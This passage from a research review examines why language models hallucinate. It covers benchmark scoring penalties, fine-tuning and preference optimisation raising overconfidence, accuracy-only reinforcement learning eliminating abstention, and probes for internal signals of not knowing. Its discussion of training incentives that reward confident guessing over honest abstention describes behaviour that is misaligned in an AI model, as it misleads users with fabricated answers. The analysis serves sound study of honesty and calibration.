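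Penalizing wrong answers can also reward a model for declining most questions. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) rescored published SimpleQA results for eight older models. GPT-4o ranked second on accuracy, with 38% correct and 61% wrong. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it fell to sixth, just below Claude 3 Haiku, which answered only 5% of the questions correctly but declined 75% of them. A program that always abstained would have outscored all eight models under this penalty.

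That result is correct under the scoring rule because each of the eight models was wrong more often than right when it answered, but it doesn't much help someone choose a model. Ravikumar recommends publishing the ranking at a range of penalties, so readers can see how harmful errors must be before a given model is no longer worth consulting.

### Would users accept more abstentions?

The best-known criticism of the proposal is commercial. In *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, a 2025 article for The Conversation, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argues that users accustomed to confident answers would quickly leave if ChatGPT answered "I don't know" to even 30% of queries. Xing compares this to an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with the display when it flagged uncertain measurements than when it showed confident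 readings, including ones that later proved inaccurate.

Xing calls 30% a conservative estimate based on the paper by Kalai and colleagues, but the paper doesn't support it. The paper's 20% figure is a hypothetical share of birthday facts that appear once in the training data, and it applies to base models. GPT-5-mini's high abstention rate on SimpleQA isn't a good guide to ordinary requests either, because SimpleQA uses questions chosen for their difficulty. We don't yet know how often a careful chatbot would decline ordinary requests or how many users would mind, and the air-quality anecdote provides little evidence about either.

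Xing also argues that estimating uncertainty takes more computation, which is affordable in medicine or finance but not in a free consumer product. The consistency check does take more, since it needs two answers and a comparison for every question, but abstaining may not always require extra computation. GPT-5-mini declined most SimpleQA questions without a second sample.

If Xing is right about users, the incentive to guess doesn't come only from benchmarks. Even if every benchmark changed its scoring, a company could still prefer a confident product. Ravikumar accepts this limit, and says benchmark reform can influence which model a company releases but not its decisions about how the product should behave.

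A different objection to stated scoring rules is that a model could learn to take account of penalties in prompts but still guess whenever a prompt contains none. People who ask a chatbot for a birthday almost never say how bad a wrong answer would be, and Kalai and colleagues concede that questions without a stated rule are closer to real use.

Kalai and colleagues still want tests to state the penalty for a wrong answer, because people don't agree on the right penalty when none is specified. Inventing the meaning of an acronym does little harm, while overstating how many people an elevator can carry could be dangerous. OpenAI's published guidelines rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't quantify the differences. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests without a stated penalty could instead measure how well a model judges the seriousness of an error,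 though they expect such tests to be hard to design. Whether current models take a stated penalty into account is a separate, empirical question.

### Do developers choose models by these scores?

In their summary for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, but argue that scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess. According to the 2026 paper, scores influence the choice of data, designs and training methods throughout development. Three of its four authors have worked at OpenAI, so they are in a position to know, but the paper gives no example of developers choosing a more accurate model over a more honest one.

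Their evidence is that developers advertise these scores. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included scores on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI has published results on the same tests. Google also presented accuracy on SimpleQA as a headline result for Gemini 3, although the benchmark's creators had not intended accuracy to be used alone. This establishes a motive but doesn't show that the motive changed how the models behave.

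Some evidence suggests that accuracy-only scoring doesn't fully explain why models guess. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy. Developers facing the same leaderboards have also produced models with very different hallucination rates, ranging from 48% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 88% for Gemini 3 Pro in the results VentureBeat reported. Accuracy-only scoring alone can't account for that spread, so the developers must have differed in their training methods or in how much they cared about errors.

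*Paper close reading* asks why leading models hallucinate less as their benchmark scores climb, if post-training aims at high scores. Part of the answer may be that a model that knows more needs to guess less often. But the author also asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and both said they didn't know. DeepSeek's current chatbot still invented a date three times in a row, then admitted ignorance when the prompt explicitly offered that option.

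Ravikumar regards this progress as the strongest objection to the claim that benchmarks must change. Ravikumar conjectures in reply that honesty training helps where a model already registers its uncertainty, but not where it is wrong about something it seems to know. Even if this is correct, a new scoring rule would not obviously help with those errors either, because a penalty can only change a model's behaviour on answers it has some reason to doubt.

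The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows that a developer can train a model to abstain even while most benchmarks don't account for abstention. About 3% of the tasks in Beam's reinforcement learning train the model to answer factual questions when it knows the answer and to abstain when it doesn't. The developers attribute this training to their principles for the model, not to any leaderboard. They check the result on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that penalizes errors, and report correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately because a single score can hide whether a model guesses too much or abstains too much.

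Graders who make mistakes may also encourage guessing. *Paper close reading* suggests that the people and models who grade answers during post-training sometimes accept plausible falsehoods. If a grader accepts an invented date 30% of the time, the invented date gets the same average score as an answer with a 30% chance of being right. An error penalty would discourage the invention only if the confidence threshold were above 30%, and better fact-checking would help more.

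Scoring rules affect a model most directly when developers also use a benchmark for training. Ravikumar's example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that developers use both to compare models and to train them by reinforcement learning. A response earns a reward only if its final number matches the answer key, so "I don't know" never earns one. Because the scoring rule acts during training, the argument no longer depends on which finished model a developer prefers.

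## Does training after pretraining make models guess more?

If rewarding correct answers makes models guess, they should guess more after such training than before it. The comparison needs care because a base model has no settled habit of declining questions, and post-training usually gives it one. Developers also train in several stages, each of which could encourage guessing. In supervised fine-tuning, the model copies example answers, including some it could not have known. In preference training, it learns to give answers that raters prefer, and raters may prefer confident ones. Reinforcement learning against an answer key is the only stage that directly rewards the model for accuracy alone.

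### Copying answers the model does not know

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the problem with training models to copy example answers in a lecture at Berkeley in April 2023. If the person writing the examples knows Adam Kalai's birthday and the model does not, training on the correct date mostly teaches the model to answer birthday questions with a date, whether or not it knows the date. If the model does know the birthday, an example answer of "I don't know" teaches it to withhold facts. The writer can't see what the model knows, so some examples will teach it to guess or to withhold. Schulman thought that models have a usable sense of their own uncertainty, and that reinforcement learning could teach them to act on it.

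Two studies from 2024 tested parts of this argument. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a mixture of facts it already knew and facts it didn't. The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and as it learned them it got more of the known ones wrong. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions the way its unfamiliar training examples were answered. It invented definite answers if those examples contained definite answers, and tended to abstain if they contained "I don't know".

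In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2024 experiment and looked for the mechanism. They asked a small Qwen model each question 20 times, with different examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as known if the model was always right and unknown if it never was. They trained the model on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on other known facts held out of training. Accuracy on these rose to 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When they trained it only on known facts, accuracy ended at about 96%.

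Schulman's account would explain the fall as a habit of answering whether or not the model knows the answer. Another possibility is that new facts displace old ones because the model has run out of room. Kaplan and colleagues tested both against a third explanation, interference between similar names. They invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names pieced together from real cities, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million invented places, the model's accuracy on real places fell by 39 percentage points when the names were city-like and by at most 4 when they were random identifiers, although it had learned the facts just as completely in both cases.

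Accuracy also fell more when the names were more similar to those of real cities. Kaplan and colleagues replaced parts of the city-like names with random characters, which gave four sets of 10,000 names at different distances from real cities in the model's internal representations. Accuracy fell by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, from the least to the most similar set.

Their explanation treats the model's memory as a set of scores. Each place has a score for every country, and the model names the country with the highest score. Training the model to place Bergadena in Greece raises Greece's score for Bergadena. It also raises Greece's score for Milan, in proportion to how much the model's representations of the two places overlap. Once Greece's score for Milan passes Italy's, the model puts Milan in Greece. This happens soonest for facts where the correct country's score was only slightly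 higher than the next.

This is good evidence against a shortage of room, but weaker evidence against Schulman's worry, which was about questions the model can't answer. The experiment tested only facts the model had known, and it measured how much accuracy the model lost, not whether it abstained less often. A random identifier is also easy to distinguish from a city's name, so the model could have learned to produce a country for anything resembling an identifier without changing how it treats cities.

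Kaplan and colleagues found a separate source of false answers. A model that has learned to associate Milan with Greece has damaged knowledge, and raising its answering threshold would help only if the model were also somewhat uncertain. The damage is avoidable. When they penalised the model for drifting from an earlier copy's answers, it learned the new facts almost as well and lost only about 2 points on the old ones. The damage was also smaller with ordinary training data. After fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and responses, the model's accuracy on known facts was 2.6 points lower than at the start.

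Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence for the habit in *KARL*, a paper mainly about training models to abstain. As a baseline, they fine-tuned two models on the reference answers to NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 32.5% of the test questions when its prompt invited it to. Afterward it abstained on none. Its share of correct answers rose from 23% to 30%, while its share of wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 70%. Llama-3.1-8B went from abstaining on 6% to abstaining on none. Both models also answered every question on three other tests.

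The training used only examples in which every question had an answer, with no reward for guessing. The result doesn't show that unknown facts in particular caused the change, because training on known facts alone might have had the same effect on abstention.

### Learning from raters who prefer confidence

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 after it. These figures cover all of post-training, so they don't show which step caused the increase. They also don't show whether the model became worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

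Human preferences may be one reason models guess more after pretraining. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, developers train a reward model to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined the preference data used for this training and found that people were biased against wording that expressed uncertainty. Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models favoured responses with high stated confidence regardless of their quality. If expressing honest doubt lowers an assistant's reward, training can teach it to sound sure even on questions that no benchmark scores.

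Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared the stages of post-training more closely, using four families of open models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3) whose developers had released the intermediate versions. In each family, one version had been through supervised fine-tuning only, and the next had also been through preference optimisation, which makes the responses that raters preferred more probable and the rejected ones less probable. Both versions answered 500 multiple-choice questions, with the options in four different orders. Moon measured overconfidence as the average probability a model gave its chosen option, minus its accuracy.

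After preference optimisation, overconfidence rose in all four families, by 0.093 on average, while accuracy fell by 0.005. Suppose a model was right on 60% of the questions and gave its choices an average probability of 65%. After preference optimisation, it would still be right on about 60%, but its average probability would be about 74%.

Moon found that the rise was consistent with sharpening, which means enlarging the differences between the scores that a model converts into probabilities. For example, a model choosing between two options might give its choice a probability of 60% on one question and 80% on another. Doubling the difference between the two options' scores raises these probabilities to about 69% and 94%, and the average confidence from 70% to about 82%. Accuracy stays the same because the model makes the same choices, and AUROC stays the same because the model is still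 more confident on the second question than on the first.

Dividing all the scores by a single number, called a temperature, can undo sharpening. Moon found that the temperature that best matched a model's probabilities to its accuracy was higher after preference optimisation in every family, so the later models needed more flattening. After this correction, the difference between the two stages ranged from −0.015 to +0.006 in calibration error and from −0.016 to +0.007 in AUROC. Moon notes that Kadavath and colleagues reported something similar in 2022. In that study, models trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated until the researchers adjusted one temperature.

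If preference optimisation had destroyed self-knowledge, confidence would have become less informative about which answers were right, and the AUROC would have fallen. No single temperature could have repaired the loss, because dividing every score by the same number can't restore information about particular questions. Preference optimisation instead changed how much probability a given degree of evidence produced. The effect on behaviour could still resemble a lower answering threshold. A model that answered whenever its probability exceeded 65% would have declined the first question in the example before sharpening and answered it afterwards, although its knowledge hadn't changed.

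Moon's models, however, became more overconfident without losing more points to guessing. When the prompt offered partial credit for abstaining, the score improved from the first stage to the second in all four model families. Most users also can't see the probabilities a model assigns to multiple-choice options, and a model may abstain in conversation for reasons that have little to do with those probabilities.

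The comparison can't establish that raters' preference for confidence caused the rise, because Moon did not vary the preference data. Any training that repeatedly favors one response over another might cause sharpening. The four families are also not fully independent, since their preference data come from two lineages and OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 use nearly the same recipe. But the rise appeared in both lineages, at 0.078 and 0.097.

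### Rewarding only correct answers

Gao and colleagues also trained the same two models by reinforcement learning with accuracy-only scoring, which gives 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one or an abstention. The training method compares each response's reward with the average for several responses to the same question. Suppose a model writes eight responses: two correct, four wrong and two abstentions. The average reward is 0.25, so training makes the correct responses more likely and discourages wrong responses and abstentions equally. If none of the eight is correct, all score zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

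So training never favors an abstention over a wrong answer, even when the model has no chance of being right. Each time training reinforces a correct answer, the model probably also learns, more generally, to answer rather than abstain. In the experiment, Llama's abstentions on NaturalQuestions fell to zero early in training, and its accuracy then rose steadily. The table gives the percentage of responses of each type before and after training. TriviaQA contains general-knowledge questions and BioASQ biomedical ones, and neither was used in training.

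| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, NaturalQuestions | 38.7 → 56.3 | 55.3 → 43.7 | 6.0 → 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 71.6 → 76.8 | 27.1 → 23.2 | 1.3 → 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BioASQ | 55.8 → 66.0 | 43.9 → 34.0 | 0.3 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NaturalQuestions | 23.0 → 37.0 | 44.5 → 63.0 | 32.5 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 49.7 → 64.2 | 33.3 → 35.8 | 17.0 → 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BioASQ | 43.2 → 60.7 | 35.0 → 39.3 | 21.8 → 0 |

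After training that rewarded only correct answers, both Llama and Qwen answered every question, as the incentive account predicts. But Llama made fewer errors than before on all three tests, because it had rarely abstained before training and its accuracy improved. Qwen, which had abstained more often, made more errors on all three. Rewarding only correct answers can therefore eliminate abstention and still reduce the number of false answers.

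Fine-tuning on reference answers, which uses no reward, also reduced abstention to zero, and it left both models with more wrong answers on NaturalQuestions than correct-only rewards did. A training set in which answering is always right may therefore be enough to remove abstention, whatever the training method. Gao and colleagues did not test whether the trained models could still tell their good answers from their bad ones, so the experiment shows a change in the decision to answer but not whether self-knowledge changed.

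Reinforcement learning on mathematics seems to have a similar effect. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems that all had answers, then tested them on problems that had none. For one test problem, they took a puzzle in which someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting from 1, and the solver must find it from the average of the rest. They deleted the information that the numbers started from 1, which leaves infinitely many solutions. After training, a model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

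Although the models were instructed to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer only 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after it. The other models also declined less often after training, on all three test sets. Most of the final rates were below 10%, but the initial rates were also low.

Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. Qwen2.5-7B then declined 81% of the unanswerable word problems, compared with 1% after training on the ordinary set. It also declined 94% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, although it had trained only on mathematics. Accuracy on answerable mathematics usually fell by 5 points or less. The smallest model barely changed when 10% of the problems were unanswerable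 and needed 30%.

Whether reinforcement learning makes models abstain less therefore depends on what it rewards. It is much less clear whether the retrained models knew their own limits. The only factual questions Shi and colleagues tested them on had no answers, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored perfectly on them.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models that developers had already released. It used 20 sets of questions that a careful respondent should not answer outright, including questions with unknown answers, missing details, false premises or outdated information. Fine-tuning for reasoning, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects in which developers train these models most.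 Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

Both studies used questions that nobody could answer as posed. To decline such a question, a model has to detect a flaw in the question, not a gap in its own knowledge, such as a birthday it never learned. A model could get worse at one of these tasks without getting worse at the other. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved but often fail to say so, which is some evidence that the failure lies in the decision to answer rather than in detecting the flaw.

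### How often current models guess

Researchers can compare a small open model before and after each stage of training, but for leading commercial models they mostly have only the finished product. Those products differ widely in their hallucination rate on the AA-Omniscience benchmark, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right. In autumn 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026) and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). The benchmark's page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

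These rates mean little without accuracy, which can be worked out for two of the models from their net scores, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. If a is accuracy and h the hallucination rate,

net score = a − h(100 − a)

Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48 and Carbon had 54, which give accuracies of about 65% and 59%. Argon's net score was outside the top three, and the third-place model had 46, so Argon's accuracy was at most about 48%. Astra had the second-highest accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. The previous Fable model had scored 68%, so Astra's accuracy was probably at least that high.

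| | Hallucination rate | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% | probably 68% or more | probably 19% or less |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% | about 65% | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% | about 59% | about 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 4% | at most about 48% | 2% or slightly more |

The models that guess more also get more questions right. Guessing would explain some of this, since a few guesses are correct, but the models may also know different amounts. Opus 5.5 gave about 7 more correct answers per 100 questions than Carbon, and about 13 more wrong ones. These totals don't show how many correct answers Opus would lose if it cut its errors to Carbon's level.

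About 93% of the answers Carbon gave were correct. If it had declined questions at random, it would also have got about 93% right by answering everything, far above the 68% that was the highest accuracy on the benchmark's page. It must therefore have mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. For this model, at least, the lack of a signal about what it knows can't be the general explanation for hallucination. The high rates of Astra and Opus 5.5 are harder to interpret, because either a weaker signal or a lower threshold for answering would produce them.

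The spread also shows that a leading model need not have a high rate. A year earlier, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of Argon's rise in its general ranking to fewer hallucinations. The rates from the two years are not strictly comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) has since removed questions that had become too easy and added new ones, but these changes are unlikely to account for a drop from 88% to 4%.

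This comparison can't show which part of training made the difference, because the four models also differ in what they know and ran at different effort settings. A low rate could come from rewarding abstention, from choosing different examples for the model to copy, or from an instruction to be cautious. To separate these causes, a developer would have to run the same test on one model after each stage of training, recording its confidence as well as its answers.

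## Do models carry an internal signal that they do not know?

To find out whether a model like GPT-6.2 Astra has a weak signal or a low threshold for answering, researchers have to measure the signal separately from the decision to answer. They can ask the model whether its answer is right, compare its answers when it is asked the same question several times, or train a probe on its activations.

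### Asking the model

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic's base models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and answer in a new prompt and asked whether the proposed answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to option A. This probability can separate correct answers from incorrect ones even if the model's written verdict would be "true" for all of them.

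P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples, but adding examples improved the calibration. On short-answer tasks, listing five of the model's own attempts also helped. For instance, a prompt asking whether James Monroe was the third US president would show that the model had also answered "Thomas Jefferson" twice. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be correct than its answers overall.

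P(True) can be computed only after an answer has been proposed. To test whether a model can predict before answering if it will be right, Kadavath and colleagues trained it to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. The model first answered each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right and 10 wrong, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "know" and 10 labelled "don't know". The researchers then fine-tuned the model, with a small added output, to predict the label from the question alone. On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.86.

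P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt. The model's P(IK) was 18% for the question "Which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" It rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the training had used only questions without accompanying text. If P(IK) measured only how obscure a question was, adding the article would not have changed it.

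The skill carried over unevenly to other tasks. When a model was trained only on trivia, its P(IK) scores had an AUROC of 0.93 on arithmetic but only 0.62 on school mathematics problems and 0.61 on guessing the missing last word of a passage. Training on the missing-word task raised the AUROC for that task to 0.85. These results show that a model can learn to separate what it knows from what it doesn't, but they don't show that it could have reported the difference without the training.

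### Comparing repeated answers

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a measure that needs no labelled examples. The model answers the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. A language model or a smaller tool then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. In the simplest version, if pᵢ is the share of answers in group i,

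semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Ten answers have an entropy of 0 if they all mean the same thing, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 if they all mean different things. When asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, one model sometimes named the correct variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. The entropy of its answers would be high even though each answer sounds certain on its own.

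Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tests, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79 for predicting whether an answer was wrong. P(True) scored 0.70, and a classifier trained on the models' final activations scored 0.69. The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and semantic entropy worked about equally well at every size. The classifier did worse when it was trained on questions from a different test than the one it was evaluated on.

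Semantic entropy can't detect an error that a model repeats every time. It can also be high when answers differ only in detail. One model sometimes dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, and the grouping step treated these as different answers. Disagreement between replies, such as DeepSeek-V3's three dates for Kalai's birthday, also doesn't show that the model had a usable sign of doubt while writing any one of them.

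### Reading the activations

Researchers can look for the signal within a single reply by training a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer questions from ten datasets, and marked each answer right or wrong. They trained a linear probe to predict the mark from the activations at a chosen layer and word, then tested it on questions not used in training.

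The probe worked best at the word that decides whether the answer is correct, such as "Hartford" in the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Earlier studies had mostly used the last word of the reply. The table gives the AUROC for two of the models.

| | Mistral-7B, trivia | Llama-3-8B, trivia | Mistral-7B, maths | Llama-3-8B, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
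| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the end of the reply | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The second row matters most for abstention because it measures the signal at the end of the question, before the model starts to answer. The signal there is weaker than at the answer itself but well above chance. The measures can also differ widely. In mathematics, Mistral's P(True) was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, while a probe reached an AUROC of 0.92.

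Orgad and colleagues found that a probe trained on one task often failed on another. Probes trained on trivia worked fairly well on other questions of factual recall, but when the new task required a different skill, a probe seldom did better than a simple score based on the model's output probabilities. They concluded that models have several signals tied to particular skills and no general one for truth.

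Results for newer models are similar. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, van Dijk (2026) used attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier words. Each of a model's attention heads divides a total weight of 1 among those words. Van Dijk measured how uneven each head's division was, averaged this over the answer, and trained a probe on the results. For three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was about 0.84 on trivia, about 0.79 on questions that combine several facts, and between 0.77 and 0.95 on school mathematics. Simple features such as the answer's length or number of digits predicted correctness barely or not at all, so the probe was not relying on them.

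A larger model can score lower than a smaller one. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) measured P(True) on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and found an AUROC of 0.71 for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. When the models stated their confidence as a percentage, the figures were 0.74 and 0.81. Kadavath and colleagues had found that self-evaluation improved with size, but they compared models from one family trained in the same way. Gemma also answered most of the questions correctly, and a strong model's remaining errors may be harder to spot.

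A model's activations may contain more information than its outputs show. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that the activations just before the answer held more information than either the model's stated confidence or the confidence calculated from its output probabilities. Outside researchers can't test this on leading commercial models because the companies don't release the activations.

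AUROC values are mostly between 0.7 and 0.95, so the lack of any internal signal can't be the general explanation for hallucination. But these values show only that something in the activations correlates with correct answers.

### Truth, recall or a familiar name?

Anyone could predict many of a model's errors without looking inside it. Questions about obscure people are harder than questions about famous ones, so a probe that only recognised obscure names would still predict errors well.

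Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this by grouping errors by how the model produced them. They gave Llama 3 and Mistral 12,293 sentences to complete, such as one ending "was born in the city of". For each wrong completion, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its predictions changed. If the predictions changed more than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated", meaning that it drew on something the model had learned about the person. One example is giving Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. They called other errors "unassociated", such as "Portland" for the birthplace of Brenda Johnston, about whom the model had learned little or nothing.

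Llama made 7,381 unassociated errors and 1,406 associated ones. The table shows how well different signals separated each kind from correct answers.

| AUROC for Llama 3 | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last word's activations | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the name's activations | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views for the name | 0.87 | 0.48 |

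Page views require no access to the model, yet they detect unassociated errors nearly as well as the best probe. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether what it recalls is true.

Part of this result follows from their method, which counts an error as associated only if the model relied on the name at least as much as it does for a typical correct answer. Associated errors and correct answers were therefore bound to look alike in that respect. But they also looked alike when the researchers corrupted the activations directly instead of blocking attention. A probe with an AUROC of 0.69 still detects something beyond recall, though too little to be dependable.

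A recall signal may be enough to keep a model from inventing birthdays. If the model detects that it has recalled nothing about Adam Kalai's birthday, it can avoid making up a date without a separate sense of truth. The same signal would help little with a false belief about someone famous.

### Can a model predict its own errors better than another model can?

If a probe measures only how hard a question is, a probe on another model's activations should predict the first model's correctness just as well. Kadavath and colleagues tested this in 2022 with two models of the same design and similar ability, trained on different text. They compared the models' P(IK) scores, each model's estimated probability that it knows the answer. Model A alone answered 650 trivia questions correctly, and model B alone answered another 826. A's average P(IK) was 46% on the questions only A got right and 41%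 on those only B got right. B's averages on the same two sets were 41% and 48%. A measure of difficulty shared by both models could not have been higher for each model on the questions only it got right, so P(IK) contained some information about the particular model, though the differences were only 5 to 7 percentage points.

Xiao and colleagues found no such advantage in larger models. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer an MMLU question correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. However, Llama answers about 78% of these questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have scored about as well. The tie is therefore weak evidence against an advantage, because it may mean only that neither model had learned much.

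Xiao and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model on the past right and wrong answers of eight models, including Gemma 3 27B. It predicted which of Gemma's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for Gemma's own P(True). Xiao and colleagues infer that predicting correctness depends on experience of past results, not on introspection. The comparison favours the small model because Gemma had not been trained to judge its answers. It does show that a second model, trained on past results, can predict correctness much better than the first model's own untrained report.

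*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) explains why any advantage of probing a model's own activations, rather than another model's, could be hard to see. The three models tested, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, got the same result, right or wrong, on about 80% of factual questions. A probe on Llama's activations that detects whether Llama knows the answer will therefore usually be right about Qwen too. Over all questions, probes on a model's own activations predicted whether it knew the answer about as well as probes on another model's.

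They then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own activations predicted its success better than the other model's did in every comparison, by about 5%, but on mathematics they gave no advantage. The factual advantage grew through the network's layers, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving stored facts. Its size is hard to interpret, because one model succeeds exactly when the other fails, so any signal the other model carries about its own success makes the prediction from its activations worse. But this effect requires models to carry such signals, so the result is good evidence that the activations reflect more than general difficulty.

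Researchers also debate whether models have privileged access to themselves, meaning information about their own states that no outsider can get from the same evidence. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to predict features of their own replies, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. After both models were trained on the same records of Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour, Llama predicted its own replies 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did. The advantage appeared only on simple tasks, not on ones with long outputs such as stories.

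*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that such a gap might come from other differences between the two models. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their replies, but neither predicted its own behavior better than the other model did. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models can report their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), models were no better at this than other models that read the same text.

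Other experiments support the idea that models have privileged access to their own workings. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models learned to describe their internal workings more accurately than other models could, even more capable ones. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its answers helped predict its behaviour better than explanations written by models from other families. None of these studies asked models to predict their own factual errors, so they are only indirect evidence about hallucination.

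A model can abstain well without privileged access, because declining questions that are hard for every model would still avoid many errors. Information about the particular model matters where models differ, for example when one has read a person's birthday and another has not.

### The argument that there is nothing to detect

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the search for an internal signal of not knowing. In reply to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, they argue that rewarding abstention can't cure hallucination because transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, have no states of knowledge or ignorance for a reward to act on.

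Those who doubt that models carry such a signal argue that a transformer learns only which pieces of text occur together, not how text relates to the world. The probability it gives a continuation therefore measures how well the continuation fits patterns in the training text, not whether it is true. When a question falls where the training text was sparse, the patterns are weaker, but the network doesn't detect a gap. It extends them anyway because it must always produce a next word. On this view, a model writes "I don't know" as it writes any other phrase, when the context resembles those where the phrase appeared in training.

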